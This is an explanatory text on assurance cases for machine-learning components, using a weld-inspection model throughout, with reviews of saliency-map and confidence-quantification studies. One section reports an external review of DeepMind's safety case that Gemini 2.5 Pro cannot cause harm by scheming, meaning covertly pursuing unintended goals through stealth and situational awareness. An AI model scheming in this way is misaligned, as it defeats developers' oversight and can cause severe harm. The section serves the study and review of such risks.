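If a safety case relies on explanations, it has to show that they are good enough for their purpose. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a GSN pattern for this. The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and the claims below it concern the method, the context and the format. The paper's worked example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a retinal scan into a tissue map, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. The last column of the table below applies the pattern to a heat map for the weld model.

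| Claim | Retinal system | Weld heat map |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sufficiently interpretable in its context. | Clinicians can follow the system's logic. | The inspector can see which part of the film led to a flag. |
| Method: it explains the right thing. | The two steps resemble a clinician's own. | It explains single outputs, which are what the inspector checks. |
| Method: it is faithful to the model. | The tissue map is a working part of the system. | Tests show that the coloured area really affects the output. |
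| Context: the time is right. | The map comes with every diagnosis. | The map appears after the inspector has recorded a verdict. |
| Context: the setting is right. | Clinicians see the map in the clinic. | The map appears on the screen where the inspector reads films. |
| Context: the audience is right. | Retinal clinicians | The inspector, as well as the developers |
| Format: the audience can understand it. | Clinicians already work with such maps. | The inspector can switch the colour off to look for faint marks. |

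Faithfulness is the hardest of these claims to support for the weld model. The retinal system avoids much of this difficulty because its map is an actual input to the second network. But both networks are opaque, so a clinician can see that the map is right without knowing whether the second network will produce the right output from it.

The weld supplier could copy this design, using one network to outline every mark on the film and another to classify each mark as significant or insignificant. An inspector who found a missed defect could then tell whether the first network had failed to outline it or the second had classified it as insignificant.

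Ward and Habli's pattern supports a claim about interpretability, which the wider case still has to connect to safety. They left trying the pattern with developers to future work.

### Different explanations for different people

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from the Alan Turing Institute, shows how much the right explanation depends on the audience. The agent is a small neural network that learned by trial and error in a simulation of London's airspace. It recommends turns and changes of altitude that keep aircraft apart and close to their planned routes. The agent is still in simulation, but the case study imagines a trial with live traffic in which a human controller accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation.

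The air traffic controller has seconds to decide and needs a reason in operational language. A contrastive explanation can be suitable, such as "the agent recommends turning aircraft A left because B is closing from the right, and would not have if B had been five nautical miles further away." A developer investigating a strange recommendation needs to know how uncertain the agent was and which of its training goals most influenced the recommendation. The regulator needs evidence that links the agent's behaviour to established standards of competence.

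The assurance claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable to the degree that each of these groups needs. The case study suggests four strategies for supporting it:

- Analyse how the training goals (safe separation, keeping to the route and avoiding excessive commands) shaped what the agent learned.
- Show that explanations help controllers without overloading them, for example by measuring response times with and without explanations.
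- Establish in advance where the agent is competent, and monitor whether live traffic stays within those limits.
- Set up oversight of the trial, with records of design decisions and clear rules for stopping.

The last two would be worth having even without explanations from the agent. The case study also warns that if the training goals give too little weight to a rare but critical situation, the agent will be consistently wrong in ways that explanations may not reveal. The study does not yet have results showing which explanation methods would work.

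### Do heat maps show what the model relies on?

Developers have long hoped that heat maps would expose false cues, such as a hospital's name on a radiograph. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues produced a heat map that highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and concluded that the model was using the watermark to recognise the horses.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps support that conclusion. They trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each carried it, so it was useless. The third had no watermarks. Models trained on the first version scored 0.92, but this fell to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that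 they relied on it.

The heat maps did not reveal this difference. Five methods, including the one used in 2019, highlighted the watermark in all three groups of models, even those trained without it. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained over 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter. Heat maps can therefore draw attention to a possible false cue, but in this experiment only the change in performance showed that the model depended on it.

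Researchers often test whether a map is faithful by removing the highlighted regions, most important first, and recording how quickly the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that the result depends on how the regions are removed. They tested methods of producing maps on a model that classifies breast MRI scans, and scored each method by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they blacked regions out, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as removing regions in random order (0.355). When they instead made the network ignore the regions, the two best methods scored 0.336, against 0.512 for random order. Most of the maps highlighted the tumour in the malignant example, so plausibility did not distinguish the faithful ones. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans,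 and the ranking of methods may differ for a better model. Still, a supplier who claims that a map is faithful should say how the test removed regions and how the map compared with a random one.

### Do heat maps help people catch errors?

Even a faithful saliency map is little use to an inspector if it looks the same for right and wrong answers. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on chest films from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the models' reported findings were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly each saliency map concentrated on the chest and checked whether this separated correct findings from false alarms.

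The heat map's concentration on the chest hardly predicted whether the model was correct. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored between 0.48 and 0.62, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for the model's own confidence. Adding the heat-map measure to an error detector based on confidence improved the detector's score by no more than 0.011. For one of the models, it made the detector worse in Hanoi, because the relation between plausible maps and correct answers was reversed there. Keeping the half of this model's Hanoi findings with the highest confidence cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps cut it only to 50%.

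Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice more, but the maps were not very precise. Among findings that radiologists had also located, the better model's hottest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The study did not test how readers would use the maps. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), one radiologist said that a heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw", but that confidence is misplaced if false alarms produce equally convincing maps.

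The best evidence in favour of heat maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked Siemens factory workers to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They randomly assigned each worker to see either an AI quality score alone or the score with a heat map of suspected defects. The heat map improved performance by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). In a similar experiment, heat maps improved radiologists' performance at finding lung lesions by 4.7 points. The participants were experts doing realistic tasks, and the design isolates the effect of the heat map.

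But the AI missed too few defects in the experiments to show how people respond to its misses. By itself, it detected 92.9% of the defective boards, missing two, and it also missed two of the seven films with lesions. The workers could therefore have improved mainly by following a good AI more closely.

Other studies give more reason for caution. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute breathing failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased AI with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also did worse after wrong feedback, and they had seen heat maps as well as the AI's diagnoses.

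Some favourable results come from weak study designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read the same scans first without heat maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of that gain could be due to their familiarity with the scans.

People's accuracy also depends on what the display shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims about which the AI was unsure. Showing them only the evidence the AI had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's judgement was right, and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. Other kinds of assistance raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

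### A heat map over a weld radiograph

When the weld model flags a film, a heat map can show the inspector where to look. If the colour covers a harmless scratch, the inspector can dismiss the false alarm more quickly. A tester could also compare the coloured area with the defect's known position to notice when the model has flagged a defective film for the wrong reason. Since heat maps can be imprecise, it would be better to require the model to mark the defect's position in its output, and to count a wrong position as a miss.

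The map is much less useful when the model outputs "clear". If the model has not responded to a defect, the map has nothing to highlight. If the model almost flagged the film, the map may show a faint patch, but the score usually shows the near miss too. In the chest study, heat maps somewhat improved detection of missed findings, but mainly after the researchers recalibrated the detector with labelled films from the new hospital.

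An empty map could even do harm by reassuring the inspector. Suppose it raises the share of the model's misses that the inspector also misses from 0.3 to 0.4. To keep the site's overall miss rate at 0.001, the model could then miss no more than 0.001 / 0.4 = 0.0025 of the defects. Showing this would take 1,197 defects without a miss instead of 898. The trial of the inspectors therefore has to use the same display as the real work, and the site should repeat the trial if someone adds a heat map.

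A collection of good heat maps also cannot replace the test of 898 defects. Suppose the supplier presents maps for 200 defects that the model caught, and every map highlights the right place. A model that misses one defect in 100 might produce maps just as good for the defects it catches as a model that misses one in 3,000, so the maps are almost no help in telling the two apart.

Heat maps are more useful for suggesting what to test. If they often highlight the lead marker that one workshop puts on its films, the supplier can test whether the model depends on it. Suppose the model flags all 50 defective films from that workshop, but only 35 when a grey patch covers the marker. The supplier should also put the same patch over an empty corner to check whether the patch itself disturbs the model. If the model still flags 49 of the 50 with the corner covered, it almost certainly relies on the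 marker, and the developers should remove such markers from the training films. This evidence comes from the changed outputs, so it is valid even if the heat map was unfaithful.

After a leak, an investigator could use the same methods to find out why the model passed the weld. A heat map might suggest that the defect had little effect on the model's output, and tracing the most influential training films might turn up several that inspectors had wrongly labelled as sound. To check whether these labels caused the miss, the developers could correct them, retrain the model and see whether it now flags the film. The investigator needs the version of the model that read the film, because a later version may give a different output and explanation. The site should therefore keep every version it has used, with a record of which one read each film.

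## Reviewing an assurance case

The people who write the weld site's assurance case want the regulator to approve the model, so someone else has to check their reasoning. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that a safety case for air traffic control may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It also describes a common failing in which reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may check its presentation and neglect its reasoning.

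### Checking one claim

To review the claim that the weld model's pfd is below one in 300, with 95% confidence, the reviewer first asks what decision the claim supports and what it covers. Here the decision is whether the site may start using the model on a list of pipe welds. If the list includes pipes up to 40 mm thick but the test report covers only pipes up to 30 mm, the site must shorten the list or extend the test. The reviewer also needs to know which version of the model the claim covers, how the inspector and the other equipment work with the model, and what change would invalidate the claim.

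The next task is to check each step of the argument. Yu and colleagues take their criteria from the GSN standard, which lists the checks in order of difficulty. Reviewers first check that they can follow the links between claims and evidence, then look for structural faults such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims. They check that the wording is complete and unambiguous before judging whether the premises are strong enough. Kaas and Habli suggest similar standards for communicating a safety claim, which should be relevant, clear, well supported and sufficiently detailed.

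A reviewer can test a single step by asking whether everything below it could be true and the claim above it still false. The claim about the miss rate depends on 898 passes and on a side-claim that the films are a random sample of the defects the model will encounter. But if the supplier digitised the test films on a better scanner than the site's, the model could catch every defect in the test and still miss faint ones in use. The argument therefore needs another side-claim, that the two scanners preserve the same detail, which the site could support by scanning some films on both.

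The reviewer then weighs the evidence. The clean result on 898 defects is strong evidence, but a second piece of evidence may add little. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for how much it adds:

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁),

where C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two pieces of evidence. Suppose that after the clean test the reviewer gives the claim a probability of 0.9. If the supplier runs the same films again, the model will pass whether or not the claim is true. Both probabilities on the right are then 1, and the reviewer's confidence stays at 0.9. A test on fresh films from another plant is more informative. If the reviewer expects the model to pass it with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, the overall chance of a pass is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75. A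 pass would raise the reviewer's confidence to 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.75 = 0.96.

The reviewer also searches for defeaters that the site's own team missed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, another plant might report that the same model missed three of its 200 defects. A model exactly at the limit would do that badly only about 3% of the time.
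- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The people who labelled the test films might have seen the model's output first.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, as the difference between the scanners does.

Suppose the test log contains another undercutting defeater. The supplier drew 940 defects at random, set aside 42 because the films were of poor quality, and tested the model on the other 898. If the site gives such films to the model in normal use, defects on them will make up about 4.5% of all the defects it receives. If the model misses 20% of these, its pfd is at least 0.045 × 0.2 = 0.009, nearly three times the limit, even if it never misses a defect on a good film.

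The site could answer by testing the model on the 42 films, but one miss would defeat the claim. It could instead send poor films to two human readers and limit the claim to good films, provided it uses the same rule to identify poor films in practice as in the test.

Finally, the reviewer decides what the remaining doubts mean for approval:

| Remaining doubt | Weld example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
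| A defeater that the site has not answered | Nobody knows how the model performs on poor films, and the site plans to use it on them. | Do not approve; ask for a test or a narrower claim. |
| A defeater that the site has answered by narrowing the claim | Poor films go to two human readers, who meet the target. | Approve for good films only, with the rule as a condition. |
| A residual risk that the site has shown to be negligible | Some defects might escape both ultrasound and radiography, but a large random sample of cut welds contained none. | Approve, and record the risk. |

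Even after approval, the claim may turn out to be false, and this possibility is part of the risk.

### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe a review of this kind for a much less familiar hazard. Google DeepMind had published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

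Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to clarifying the main claim beforehand and inviting comments on a draft. They used Assurance 2.0 and worked through the following steps:

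1. They studied safety cases and the review method.
2. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early.
3. They checked the scope of the case, the decision it supported, its structure and its logic.
4. They built a model of the system that the case seemed to cover.
5. They listed ways in which the AI model could cause severe harm and developed four of them in detail.
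6. They weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples to the main premises.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case is inadequate.

Some of the flaws they found concerned scope. The main claim covered any severe harm, but most of the text was about harm from scheming. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or published it only as research.

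Other flaws concerned the reasoning and the evidence. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, but the CrowdStrike loss is enough to challenge DeepMind's assumption.

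The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in actual use. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself but had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. The published case had no structured record of hazards and no numerical risk targets.

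The two reviewers who tried to weigh the evidence formally found that this helped them consider the evidence from several angles, but they did not use the results directly. The team also noted that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them send the case back early and ask for the missing information. A regulator reviewing the weld model could send the case back as soon as it found that the welds were not listed.

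This review shows that a small outside team can find serious gaps in a published case. It is less clear how much the structured method contributed, because the reviewers had already noticed many of the problems when they first read the case alone. They also did not use the structured work to develop some of their early doubts, such as whether the ability to scheme is all or nothing. One author, Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, and the team did not compare its results with those of a separate group using another method.

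### Criticisms of assurance cases

Leveson argued in 2011 that asking developers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. She preferred hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also objected that most writing on safety cases explained how to prepare them or gave opinions about them, without showing that they worked.

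Defenders reply that a case gives critics something specific to challenge. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare its authors to defence lawyers, who may argue one side as strongly as they can because someone else argues the other. The DeepMind reviewers followed Leveson's own advice by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This arrangement fails if the critics have much less time and information than the authors. Confirmation bias could also lead a supplier preparing a reliability argument to set aside 42 awkward films, and a reviewer would need the test log to notice.

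The Nimrod Review (2009) raised a different concern, that safety cases can become paperwork. Charles Haddon-Cave led this inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the fire hazard. They largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and treated the case as a way to document this.

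Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, easier to understand and focused on the main risks, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". A reviewer can also look for signs that people use the case, for example by asking the inspectors at the weld site which defects the model is most likely to miss and what they would do if it began to miss more. If they cannot answer, even a well-argued case gives them little protection.

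There is still little evidence on whether assurance cases improve decisions. Safety practice improved after companies adopted them, but the companies changed other things at the same time, so the improvement may have had other causes. Individual reviews such as DeepMind's show that critics can find flaws, but not that decision-makers then choose better. A more direct test would give two groups of assessors the same evidence about several systems, some with known dangerous faults. One group would also receive a structured argument, and researchers would compare how often each group approved a dangerous system. Without such results, a regulator can reasonably ask for a case because it exposes assumptions, but should not assume that having one makes an accident less likely.

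### Calculating confidence in an argument

Some researchers have tried to make reviews less subjective by calculating assurance confidence, the probability that a claim in the case is true. An assessor assigns a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these numbers into a probability for the main claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 such techniques for NASA. Most proposers supported their technique with an example that gave a plausible answer, and only two offered any empirical test. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the technique would still give a sensible answer. They found counterexamples to nine of the 12 techniques.

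One of the nine, by Denney, Pai and Habli, calculates confidence in a claim as a weighted average of confidence in the items below it. In their example, confidence that a computation is correct is the average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof that the software meets that specification. Suppose an assessor is certain that the proof is correct (1.0) and almost certain that the specification is wrong (0.05). With equal weights, confidence in the computation is 0.525. It should be close to zero, because software that implements a wrong specification will almost certainly compute the wrong thing.

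Averaging would do the same to the weld case. Suppose the reviewer gives four of its five sub-claims a confidence of 0.98 and the claim about the miss rate only 0.05. The average is 0.79, which looks fairly reassuring although the model almost certainly misses too many defects.

Multiplying the figures avoids this result but makes confidence fall rapidly as a case grows. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried it on a fragment, with only seven components, of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Each component needed a confidence of about 99.3% to give 95% overall. They doubted that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for judgements about the future. Multiplication also treats every extra claim as another chance of failure. If a reviewer has a confidence of 0.9 in each of two different tests that support the same claim, the product is 0.81, although the second test should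 have increased confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplication for general use, although they had proposed it. Their new method uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several sub-claims. For example, sub-claims about different circumstances, such as pores and lack of fusion, need a different formula from sub-claims based on two kinds of evidence about the same defects. They also calculate confidence only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters, so a weld case with a discredited miss rate would fail before anyone calculated an average.

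Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that the new method is not vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That is a lower standard than Graydon and Holloway's, which was to validate a technique by controlled experiments or historical studies before using it to approve critical systems. Many practitioners are also sceptical. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, in which 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. For the weld model, reviewers could use the numbers to help find the claim that most needs more evidence, but a total of 0.95 would not be a good reason to approve the model.

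### Language models as reviewers and authors

Reviewing a long case takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to large language models. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving car. They used each of the four GSN criteria with three kinds of instructions and ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

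Some of the reviews were useful. In the infusion pump case, DeepSeek-R1 found no evidence for the claim that the overdose hazard had been dealt with, and it suggested what evidence to add. Detailed step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative. Average scores improved from 2.65–3.65 to 1.1–2.05 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

But all four models sometimes produced false details, such as parts of the argument that did not exist, and they failed to list all the duplicate labels when asked to. Their average ratings were similar, but they rated different cases highly. On a statistical measure of agreement, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, they scored between −0.16 and 0.15. A favourable rating from one of these models would therefore provide almost no evidence for the weld case.

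Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each assurance case, so they could not measure how many the models missed. One person scored all the reviews for usefulness and accuracy. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Newer ones may make fewer errors, but a fair test would still need cases with known flaws.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, reports two small experiments on other parts of the work. In one, Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a logical notation so that software could check the reasoning. The model changed or lost the meaning of 36 claims, about 13%, often by dropping a qualification. Translating the claims back into English exposed many of these errors but could not reveal mistakes the model made consistently in both directions.

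In the other experiment, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro searched a project report for defeaters. They found many of the same risks, and each found some that the other had missed. Neither found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they identified its general class. He also tried using the overlap between their lists to estimate how many defeaters both had missed, as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. For one list of 40, this suggested about 70 in total, but Bloomfield called the method speculative. It assumes that the two searches are independent, and models with similar training data may overlook the same problems, which would make the estimate too low.

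Bloomfield was also concerned about the effect on people. A long, persuasive list of possible defeaters can bury the important ones and take the place of thinking. Part of the value of writing a case comes from struggling to understand the system, and engineers may lose this if a model writes the case for them. At the weld site, it would be sensible for reviewers to write down their own doubts first, then use a language model to look for others and check each suggestion against the case.

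In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) asked whether the enthusiasm for such tools has a scientific basis. They were responding partly to a US aviation roadmap that suggested AI could generate certification documents automatically. According to Yu and colleagues, Graydon and Lehman reviewed existing work and concluded that a definite answer needs more research.

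Barrett, Fox and colleagues proposed using language models to supply the probabilities for a confidence calculation. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, which played 40 kinds of expert, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave estimates in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

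The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. They report that it was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. Its probabilities were also less extreme, and a well-calibrated forecaster can still be poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The questions did not concern safety cases, and the researchers acknowledge that the model performed poorly when the answer depended on recent developments.

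They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was to hold. Seven of the answers were between 62% and 73%, too close together to show much about which defeater matters most. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times, got similar answers, and counted this consistency as an advantage. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. If the panel gave a 70% chance that the weld test used unrepresentative films, the reviewer would still have to compare the films with the site's own.

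## Choosing between the two arguments, or combining them

The owner of an AI component has to decide how much of its justification to base on a measured failure rate. The choice depends mainly on the component's reliability target, its operating environment and how often the component changes.

### Five questions to ask

1. How demanding is the target? If the owner can collect enough independent test cases, roughly 3 divided by the permitted probability of failure on demand (pfd), a mainly statistical justification is feasible. If not, the owner needs a broader case with other kinds of evidence, or a system that demands less of the component.
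2. Does the owner know the operational profile, and is it stable? A failure rate is an average over the inputs met in use, so a known and stable profile favours statistics. If the profile is unknown or changing, the owner needs a broader case that covers each operating condition separately and explains how monitoring will detect new ones.
3. Can someone check the correct answers cheaply? If experts disagree about the right answer, or can establish it only for easy inputs, a count of failures means little, and a broader case has to explain why the outputs are acceptable.
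4. Can the system tolerate a failure, or at least detect it? If other equipment or people usually catch failures, the target is modest and an average rate is a sensible measure. If one unnoticed failure could kill someone, a regulator will also want to know how it could happen and what would limit the harm, which calls for a broader case.
5. How often will the model change? A long test is worthwhile for a model that stays the same for years, but a model that changes every month would be out of date before the test ended. Its owner needs a case that also covers how the team makes and checks changes.

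A mainly statistical justification suits the weld model fairly well. The model does not change in use, ultrasound or cutting can establish whether a weld is sound, and the site could collect 898 defects if other plants contribute films. But the welding process may change, and nobody will notice a miss when it happens. The site therefore needs a broader case that includes the measured miss rate and also covers the inspector, the monitoring and the source of the films.

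The answers would be nearly the opposite for a language model that summarises maintenance records for plant operators. Operators ask it unpredictable questions, two good summaries of the same record can differ, and its supplier may update it without notice. Tests would still be useful evidence, but only as part of a broader case.

Owners can sometimes change an answer by redesigning the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that how reviewers should evaluate a claim depends on how far they can check it directly. If they can check it fully, they can decide whether it is right within a stated tolerance. If they can check only part of it, they have to state their confidence and remaining doubts. If the system does not yet exist, they can only judge whether it is reasonable to extrapolate from similar ones. The paper adds that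 a different design can make a claim easier to check. For example, the operators' language model could quote the relevant records instead of summarising them, so that software could check every quotation.

A broader case does not make a very strict target easier to meet, because good development records cannot establish a pfd below one in a million either. An owner who needs a pfd that low has to add independent protection or not use the component.

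### Two acceptance criteria

"Safe enough" can mean that the risk is below a fixed limit or as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The limit might come from the performance of people or existing systems, or from the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, under which a new technology must not add significantly to the risk of death that people already face.

Meeting one criterion does not guarantee meeting the other. If no developer could get the weld model below one miss in 50, the site might have done everything practicable and still have an unacceptable model. A model that just met the limit of one in 300 would fail the ALARP test if a cheap change could halve its misses. An assurance case can therefore split near the top into two claims, which need different evidence:

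| Stage | Evidence that the model meets the limit | Evidence that the risk is ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The limit and the conditions it covers | Requirements that steer developers towards safer choices |
| Construction | None | Reasons for the choice of data, model and training method |
| Analysis during development | None | Results showing when further work stopped bringing worthwhile gains |
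| Final testing | A failure rate, with a confidence level, on representative films that the developers have not used | None |
| Operation | Checks that real use still matches the tested conditions | Data for later improvements; precautions when the model is uncertain |

Developers can rarely say in advance how much work on a model is enough, so the ALARP argument needs a stopping rule. Suppose the weld developers keep a set of 300 difficult films and add training films in batches. The model misses 24 of the difficult films at first, then 11, then 9, then 9 again. If other measures have also stopped helping, the developers can argue that another batch would cost far more than it is worth. Because the 300 films were chosen to be difficult, these counts do not show that the model meets the limit.

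A statistical test supports only the claim about the limit, so in the UK even a perfect test would leave half of the argument to write.

### Doubt about the claim itself

A safety claim can be wrong even after a careful review. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe a dependability case as reasoning that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence. A claim about a pfd therefore needs two numbers, the limit p and the probability c that the component meets it. If the claim is true, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most p. If it is false, the chance could be as high as 1. The worst case overall is

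c × p + (1 − c) × 1.

Bishop and colleagues applied this in 2024 to a new type of aircraft. Suppose that an argument shows that the probability of an accident is at most one in a million per flight, and that the argument has a 90% chance of being correct. The bound for the first flight is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

This is the lowest bound that follows from the two stated numbers, not a prediction that one flight in ten will crash. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt, so proving a limit of one in a billion with the same confidence would leave the bound at about 0.1.

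An assessor can replace the 1 with a smaller number if they know something about how bad a wrong claim could be. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, and that the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then accepts a risk of up to about one in 1,000. The percentages are illustrative. To find realistic ones, Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much.

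*Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) shows that a fallback argument for a second safety claim, even a modest one, can also improve the bound during early operation. Suppose the weld site is 90% confident that the model misses no more than one defect in 300, and certain that it misses no more than one in 20. The bound is then 0.9/300 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.008, compared with 0.103 without the fallback. Strigini points out that a fallback argument would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but that regulators like to see one and are right to do so.

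### Combining a prior belief with test results

This problem arose in the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that the reactor's software-based protection system originally needed a pfd of 0.0001. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on the quality of the software's development and extensive analysis of the software, and later statistical tests supported it.

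At one stage, people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, they could treat 0.001 as certain. Under the worst-case formula, keeping the chance of failure to at most 0.001 requires an assessor to be 99.91% sure that the pfd is below 0.0001, which few could justify before testing.

Test results make the requirement much easier to meet. In the simplest form of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most p with probability c. The least favourable prior is the one consistent with this statement that gives the highest chance of failure after the observed tests.

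For the weld model, let c = 0.9 and p = 1/300. Before testing, the worst prior places a probability of 0.9 on a pfd of exactly 1/300 and 0.1 on a pfd of 1. The chance of missing the next defect is then

0.9/300 + 0.1 = 0.103.

A model with a pfd of 1 would miss the first test defect, so a clean test rules it out. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior now places the 0.1 on a smaller value, z. After n tests without a miss, Bayes' rule gives the chance of missing the next defect as

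[c × p × (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [c × (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × (1 − z)ⁿ].

The assessor uses the value of z that makes this largest. If z is close to p, a wrong claim does little harm, and if z is large, the model would almost certainly have failed the test. For 100 clean tests, the worst value is about 0.0136, and the calculation is as follows:

1. A model with a pfd of 1/300 passes 100 tests with probability 0.716, and 0.9 × 0.716 = 0.645.
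2. A model with a pfd of 0.0136 passes with probability 0.254, and 0.1 × 0.254 = 0.0254.
3. The probability of the worse model falls from 10% to 0.0254 / (0.645 + 0.0254), or 3.8%.
4. The chance of missing the next defect is at most 0.962/300 + 0.038 × 0.0136 = 0.0037.

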